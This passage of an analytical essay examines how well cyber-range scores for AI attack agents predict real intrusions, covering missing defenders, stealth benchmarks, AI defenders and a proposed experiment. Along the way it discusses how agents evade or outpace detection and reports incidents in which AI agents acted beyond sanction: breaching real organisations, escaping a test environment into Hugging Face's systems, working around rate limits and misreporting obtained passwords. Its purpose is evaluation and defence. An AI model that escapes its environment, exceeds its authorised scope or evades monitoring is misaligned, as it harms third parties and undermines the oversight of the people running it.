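Detecting the 25-point difference between the original and the ordinary copy would take about 60 runs on each network. At two hours per run and the hourly costs in Happe and Cito's 2026 study, this would cost about $420 with Gemini-3-Flash and $5,100 with Claude Opus 4.7. Detecting the 10-point difference would take more than 350 runs on each, so a small effect of memory could easily go unnoticed.

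The agent also has to fail some of the time. If it takes over every network in every run, researchers cannot tell from its success rates whether recognition helped. They would then have to compare how quickly it captured each domain, or reduce its token budget until it failed in about half the runs.

A large drop in score on the disguised copies would show that GOAD scores overstate how well the agent would do on a similar network it did not recognise. If the score did not drop, the agent's success probably did not depend on remembering names and passwords, but it might still have recognised the arrangement of five servers in three domains and two forests. Researchers could check for this by searching the logs of the disguised runs for the name GOAD, which the agent would have little reason to mention unless it had recognised the lab.

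## Missing defenders and simplified networks

Even on a test network it has never read about, an agent may have an easier task than in a company, where someone might notice and stop the attack. When AISI announced the first complete run of The Last Ones in April 2026, it acknowledged that the range did not penalize models for actions that would set off an alarm. In July, AISI wrote that its ranges still had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalties for triggering alerts. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's range designers, had already listed poor representation of monitoring among the weaknesses of older tests and described plans for ranges with defensive tools.

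A hardened network has few weaknesses for an intruder to use, while a defended network has software or people that notice an intruder and respond. GOAD is not hardened. Happe and Cito compare it to a badly maintained company network, and its only defence is Microsoft's antivirus software on most of its servers. Zero Energy, by contrast, was hardened but not well defended.

### What the test networks leave out

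Without security staff, an agent keeps everything it has captured until the run ends. In a company, a security team could disconnect a machine or reset a password halfway through the attack, so leaving the team out raises the agent's score. But a network without people also lacks some routes of attack. An intruder can deceive employees, and an administrator who logs in to inspect a suspicious server may leave her password hash and Kerberos tickets in its memory.

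Leaving out detection software also raises scores, but perhaps by less than one might expect. *StealthCup* (2025) describes a contest that rewarded attackers for staying unnoticed on a realistic network. Of the 32 attack techniques the contestants used, 11 got past every detection system in the study. The open-source systems had false-positive rates above 90%, and the commercial ones raised fewer false alarms but missed critical techniques. The contestants were trying to avoid detection, so these systems would probably catch more of an agent's actions if it made no effort to hide them.

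Even a range with detection software may not penalize an agent for setting off alarms. The agent can then scan every machine and try every idea, which raises its score. It also has no reason to be careful, so an agent that is noisy on such a range might still be able to operate more quietly.

The lack of ordinary traffic can lower an AI system's score. Employees who log in and open files give an intruder passwords to intercept and sessions to exploit, and their activity makes the intruder's harder to spot. GOAD's scripted users simulate a little of this activity. Zero Energy had no real users, according to Help Net Security. In a test with defenders, an otherwise silent network would make their job too easy because almost all the activity would come from the attacker.

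A larger network can be harder or easier to attack. Thousands of irrelevant machines use up an agent's time and tokens, and the agents that Liu and colleagues tested already wasted many steps on ranges of about 20 machines. But each extra machine is also another place where someone may have made a mistake. If one machine in a thousand has a weakness that would give an intruder a useful foothold, a network of 20 machines has a 2% chance of containing at least one such machine, while a network of 5,000 has a 99% chance. Forgotten old systems raise the risk further in real companies, and Zero Energy had none of them.

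Most test networks also guarantee that an attack route exists. If 40% of companies had a usable route and an agent found it 60% of the time, the agent would succeed at 24% of companies but score 60% on a range with a guaranteed route. However, a range with only one planted route may be harder to attack than a neglected company's network, which may have several unplanned routes.

These effects do not cancel out predictably. The missing defenders almost certainly matter most for a well-run company, while the missing clutter may matter more for a neglected one.

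### How detection changes the task

A useless action uses up only time and tokens on an undefended range, but it can end the attack on a defended network. A careless agent can already set itself back by crashing servers or locking accounts, and Happe and Cito add that merely exploring a network can trigger intrusion detection. They describe automated detection software as an active adversary, which means the agent must contend with an opponent as well as search the network.

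An agent facing defenders has to limit its actions. If each action had an independent 1% chance of alerting a team that then ended the attack, an agent that needed 138 actions, the average in the GOAD runs that *PentestJudge* graded, would go unnoticed only 25% of the time (0.99¹³⁸ ≈ 0.25). At 0.1% per action, it would go unnoticed 87% of the time. Real actions differ greatly in how visible they are, but the calculation shows why taking fewer actions can matter more than performing each one well.

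Avoiding detection requires judgement that undefended ranges barely test. Before each step, the agent has to weigh what it might learn against the risk of revealing itself. It also has to recognise when it has enough information and stop looking. An agent that searches every server for a password it already has may get a perfect score on The Last Ones but be caught on a company's defended network.

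Retries are also much less useful against a defended network. The formula for the probability of at least one success in several attempts assumes that each attempt faces the same network, but after a failed attack, a company may change its passwords and watch more closely, making the second attempt harder than the first.

AI models could become more dangerous to defended networks by getting faster, even if they get no stealthier. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that an attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" detection and response. Suppose the first alarm comes after one hour and the security team cuts the agent off 12 hours later. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, would already have finished, but a run of its median length, 15.4 hours, would not.

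Detection can also come too late to prevent harm. AISI discovered its own agents' unsanctioned actions in July 2026, after its security team noticed unusual data transfers. By then, the agents had already targeted outsiders.

### Honeypots and a simulated defender

Four of the eight ranges in AgentCyberRange require agents to get past defences. Liu and colleagues installed software that blocks common attack programs on some of the machines. Other machines restart periodically, so an agent that has not secured a way back in loses its access. Some ranges contain honeypots, which are fake services set up only to reveal intruders. In some ranges, a simulated defender watches for suspicious activity, such as repeated failed logins, and reacts to it.

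The agents were better at getting around blocks than at avoiding detection. When antivirus software removed one of their programs, they could alter it and quickly regain access. But they repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warnings in the logs, which would have given a security team a good chance of tracing the attack.

No defender stopped GPT-5.5 in one range that the paper describes as defended. It took over machines in three successive sections of the network but failed to find the credentials for the last part of the attack.

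AgentCyberRange shows how agents behave against some defences, but not how much those defences lower their scores. The defended ranges also differ from the others in their machines, weaknesses and layouts, so a lower score on one of them could have many causes. The score counts only captured machines, so setting off a honeypot does not lower it unless something in the range reacts.

### How carefully agents work

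In *StealthBench*, Dawson and Wood (2026), who work in offensive security, tried to measure stealth directly. They based their 14 tasks on 11 mistakes that agents had made in real testing work. In one, an agent found a secret key and then included it in a file upload, and the target's logs recorded the key.

Each task is a small web application with a hidden flag, and an agent can solve it carefully or carelessly. The instructions do not mention stealth. After each run, three language models read the full record and vote on whether the agent broke any of the task's rules of good practice.

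The agents solved the task in 68.4% of the 771 runs, but the judges considered only 43.8% of all runs both successful and clean. That means they faulted more than a third of the successes. The last column of the table is recalculated to give each of the 14 tasks equal weight.

| Model | Solved | Solved cleanly | Solved cleanly, tasks weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 53.8% | 45% |
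| Kimi K3 | 92% | 52.5% | 44% |
| GLM 5.2 | 87% | 50.4% | 43% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65% | 41.1% | 35% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47% | 40.0% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59% | 35.7% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 34.8% | 34% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 41% | 34.8% | 30% |

The recalculation matters because the models did not attempt each task equally often. Claude Opus 4.8 had ten runs on each of the seven tasks that it sometimes solved cleanly, but only five to nine on each of the seven that it never did. Dawson and Wood write that unequal numbers of runs do not distort the scores, but this is true only if every model has the same mix of tasks. When every task has equal weight, Opus's lead over Nemotron shrinks from about 14 points to 5.

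Nemotron and Trinity solved the fewest tasks, but about 85% of their successes were clean, compared with 66% for Opus. This may be because they mostly solved tasks in which the obvious route was also the clean one, which is a simpler explanation than Dawson and Wood's suggestion that these models may be more cautious. Every model solved every run of one task cleanly, while in another task the agents succeeded in 70% of runs but never cleanly. A weak model that cannot solve tasks like the second one has fewer unclean successes to lower its percentage.

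The benchmark also measures more than the chance of detection. Some of its six criteria concern noise and recognisable traffic, while others concern deleting data or mixing private notes into a report. A careful tester should avoid all of these, but a security team might never notice some of them. Nobody was defending the applications, and human experts have not yet checked the judges' verdicts. Each pair of judges agreed on about 90% to 94% of the runs, but they could still have been wrong where they agreed, and all three were among the eight models in the table.

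The harness may have caused some of the failures. It stopped every command after 30 seconds, but some of the applications required an agent to wait 60 seconds after sending too many requests. This is the same kind of problem as the ten-minute limit in Cochise.

Still, in some runs the agents showed a lack of restraint that would be a disadvantage on a defended network. Dawson and Wood examined eight careless successes in which the models had written down their reasoning. In several, the agent understood that the application was limiting its requests but treated the limit as an obstacle to get around. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol kept testing after it had the flag. The researchers chose these cases for their detailed reasoning, so the cases do not show how common such behaviour is.

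A company may not catch an agent even if it leaves many traces. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), a study of attack agents, found that the agents' actions left the kinds of traces that standard monitoring products look for. It leaves the question of which traces would raise an alarm to future work.

### Evasion and hardened targets

Irregular's results are the clearest sign that evasion may lag behind other skills. In its short exercises, average success in finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, while average success in evasion rose from 51% to 52%.

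If this pattern is general, it weakens the argument that a missing defender helps every model equally and so doesn't change the trend. Scores on undefended ranges could rise quickly while success against a competent security team rises much more slowly.

The evidence is thin, however. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 short exercises at least once. It averaged 100% in the other two categories, so both of the exercises it never solved must test evasion. Irregular does not say how many evasion exercises there are. If there are only five, an average of 52% could mean that the model solves three of them about 87% of the time and never solves the other two. A set that small might not show a real improvement.

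Irregular found that success did not extend to "fully hardened targets", but this finding concerns how well real products resist attack, not how a security team responds. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 product challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the hardest. The evaluators sometimes removed a layer of protection from these products. For one browser exploit, they switched off the sandbox that separates web content from the rest of the computer, so the exploit alone would not have taken over an ordinary browser.

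Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model can reach the Critical level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" from only a high-level goal. Someone who counts Zero Energy as a hardened target will think a model is closer to that level than someone who judges by Irregular's hardest challenges.

In April, AISI announced that it would test models on ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy implements part of that plan. The range had automated endpoint protection, which did not stop the two Astra models, but it had no security operations centre and no human or AI response to incidents, according to Help Net Security. The software may have raised alarms that a security team could have acted on.

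AISI also had to switch off Credential Guard, which protects hashes and tickets, because it worked poorly on the range's virtual machines. Zero Energy was weaker in this respect than a new company network with the current Windows defaults. The servers' security updates dated from before September 2026. It is unclear whether the models benefited.

### An AI defender

Alias Robotics, which sells AI security software, reports the largest effect from an active defender. Its press release *Operating cyber defense at AI speed* (2026) claims that attackers' success fell from 100% to 0% once an AI system defended the network. The release mentions full prevention in "multiple configurations", which suggests that some attacks still succeeded in others.

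*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) appears to describe the same work. The defender is a language model that periodically checks logs and network traffic. When it sees signs of an attack, it can block connections, stop programs, change passwords, isolate machines or set up decoys. It has administrator passwords, a full description of the network and access to the monitoring systems. On one platform, it also started 30 minutes before the attacker.

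A company's defenders know their own network, so much of this advantage is realistic. But the head start makes the result hard to interpret. If the defender repaired the weaknesses before the attacker arrived, the attacks failed because of those repairs, and the result is weak evidence about the defender's ability to detect attacks. A fair comparison would include a run in which the defender makes its repairs and then stops monitoring the network.

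The press release does not give the number of runs either. If the attacker failed in all of five defended runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 43%, by the Wilson method. It would also help to know whether the company's ordinary services kept working, because a defender can stop any attack by disconnecting every machine, but no company could operate that way.

### How many organisations resemble an undefended range

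Many real organisations are also poorly defended, which is the best reply to the objection about missing defenders. A small firm may have antivirus software but nobody to read its warnings at night. A test without a security team is a fairly good model of such a firm.

How much this reply matters depends on how common these firms are. Suppose 30% of companies have no monitoring, 50% have only automated protection and 20% have a competent security team. If an agent succeeds against 60%, 30% and 5% of these groups respectively, it succeeds against 34% of all companies, and more than half of its victims are unmonitored. The 60% score from a range without defenders would be nearly double the overall rate, but it would be the right figure for the unmonitored companies, which suffer most.

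Nobody seems to have measured those shares. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the National Cyber Security Centre thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks, but this is an informed opinion and doesn't include a number. Microsoft's figures on breached domain controllers cover organisations that attackers had already chosen and entered, so they cannot show how many other companies have the same weaknesses. A useful survey would inspect a random sample of companies and record their misconfigurations and how long they take to respond to an alarm.

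One case suggests that even careful organisations have weaknesses they don't know about. AISI spent two weeks using AI models to search a test copy of its defended cloud platform. The search found several real problems, including a misconfiguration that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Nobody had planted the misconfiguration, but AISI's staff directed the search, so the result is weak evidence of what an agent could do alone.

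### What real intrusions can show

A range score has predictive validity if models that score higher also succeed more often against real organisations. Real intrusions seem like the natural test of this, and AI has now done much of the work in several of them.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made the main decisions. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. The campaign shows that agents can carry out much of an attack on real networks, but it was not autonomous in the sense used in range tests.

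Accidents during testing come closer to that sense. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. OpenAI's models also broke out of a test environment and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Dawson and Wood, the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Hugging Face's staff could not at first use commercial AI models to investigate, because those models' safeguards blocked their requests.

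These cases show that success on a test network can carry over to real ones. In the accidents, nobody had prepared the victims' systems for the agents or built an attack path into them.

These incidents cannot provide a success rate, because nobody knows how many attempts there were. "A small number" out of about 30 describes only one campaign, with human help, against targets that the attackers selected. The figure of three breached organisations counts only successes. The number of test runs is not the right denominator either, because most of the agents in those evaluations were presumably not trying to attack real companies.

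The attacks that become public are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose agents make 100 attacks and 20 succeed, for a true success rate of 20%. If investigators learn of half the successes and 5% of the failures, they know of ten successes and four failures, and the rate appears to be 71%. If successful agents are hard to notice and clumsy ones are not, investigators might instead learn of two successes and 40 failures, and the rate would appear to be 5%.

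Authorised penetration tests would avoid this problem, because the testers can record every attempt. AISI has said it will track how AI-assisted testing campaigns perform on real systems. If several models attacked the same companies with permission, researchers could check whether the models ranked in the same order as on The Last Ones or Zero Energy. Companies that agree to such tests probably have better security than average, so the success rate would not apply to companies in general, but the ranking would still be informative.

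### The same network with and without defences

To measure how much defenders matter, researchers could run the same agents on identical copies of one network and switch the defences on one at a time. The machines, weaknesses, starting information and token budget would stay the same. Six conditions would cover the main questions.

| Condition | What it would show |
|---|---|
| No defences or users | The score on a typical test range |
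| Simulated users only | Whether ordinary activity helps the agent |
| Endpoint protection only | How often automatic blocking stops an attack |
| Monitoring without a response | When the agent sets off its first alarm |
| Monitoring with a response | Whether the agent can avoid or outpace defenders |
| Everything together | Whether the defences strengthen each other |

Monitoring without a response is especially useful because it does not interrupt the run, so researchers could use a single set of runs to calculate whether teams with different response times could have stopped the agent. If the first alarm comes after two hours and the agent takes over the domain after 15, any team that needs less than 13 hours to respond could have stopped it. This assumes that the team recognises the alarm as serious, which the last condition would test by adding false alarms from ordinary users.

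The best starting point for the responding defender is a program with fixed rules and a fixed delay. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* used a language model, which may respond differently to the same attack each time, adding variation unrelated to the attacker. Human defenders would be more realistic but harder to compare. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compared automated defenders with only five people, who could use just one monitoring dashboard and a list of predefined actions. That study varied the user traffic, the attacker's strategy and the network layout, so such changes are practical on a range.

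An experienced tester would have to confirm that the network is still solvable with endpoint protection switched on. Otherwise a score of zero might only mean that the software had blocked the last route. The agents should also be told that detection can end the run, because an agent that doesn't know this may be noisy only for lack of a reason to be quiet. Telling half of the agents would show how much of the noise comes from a lack of skill.

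About 32 runs per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 60%. Six conditions would take 192 runs. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost and time on Zero Energy, those runs would cost about $32,000 and take about 123 days on one copy of the network, or 12 days on ten copies. Human teams could face fewer runs afterwards. Their shifts should include days without attacks, since defenders who know an intruder is present will look much harder than a company's staff on an ordinary night.
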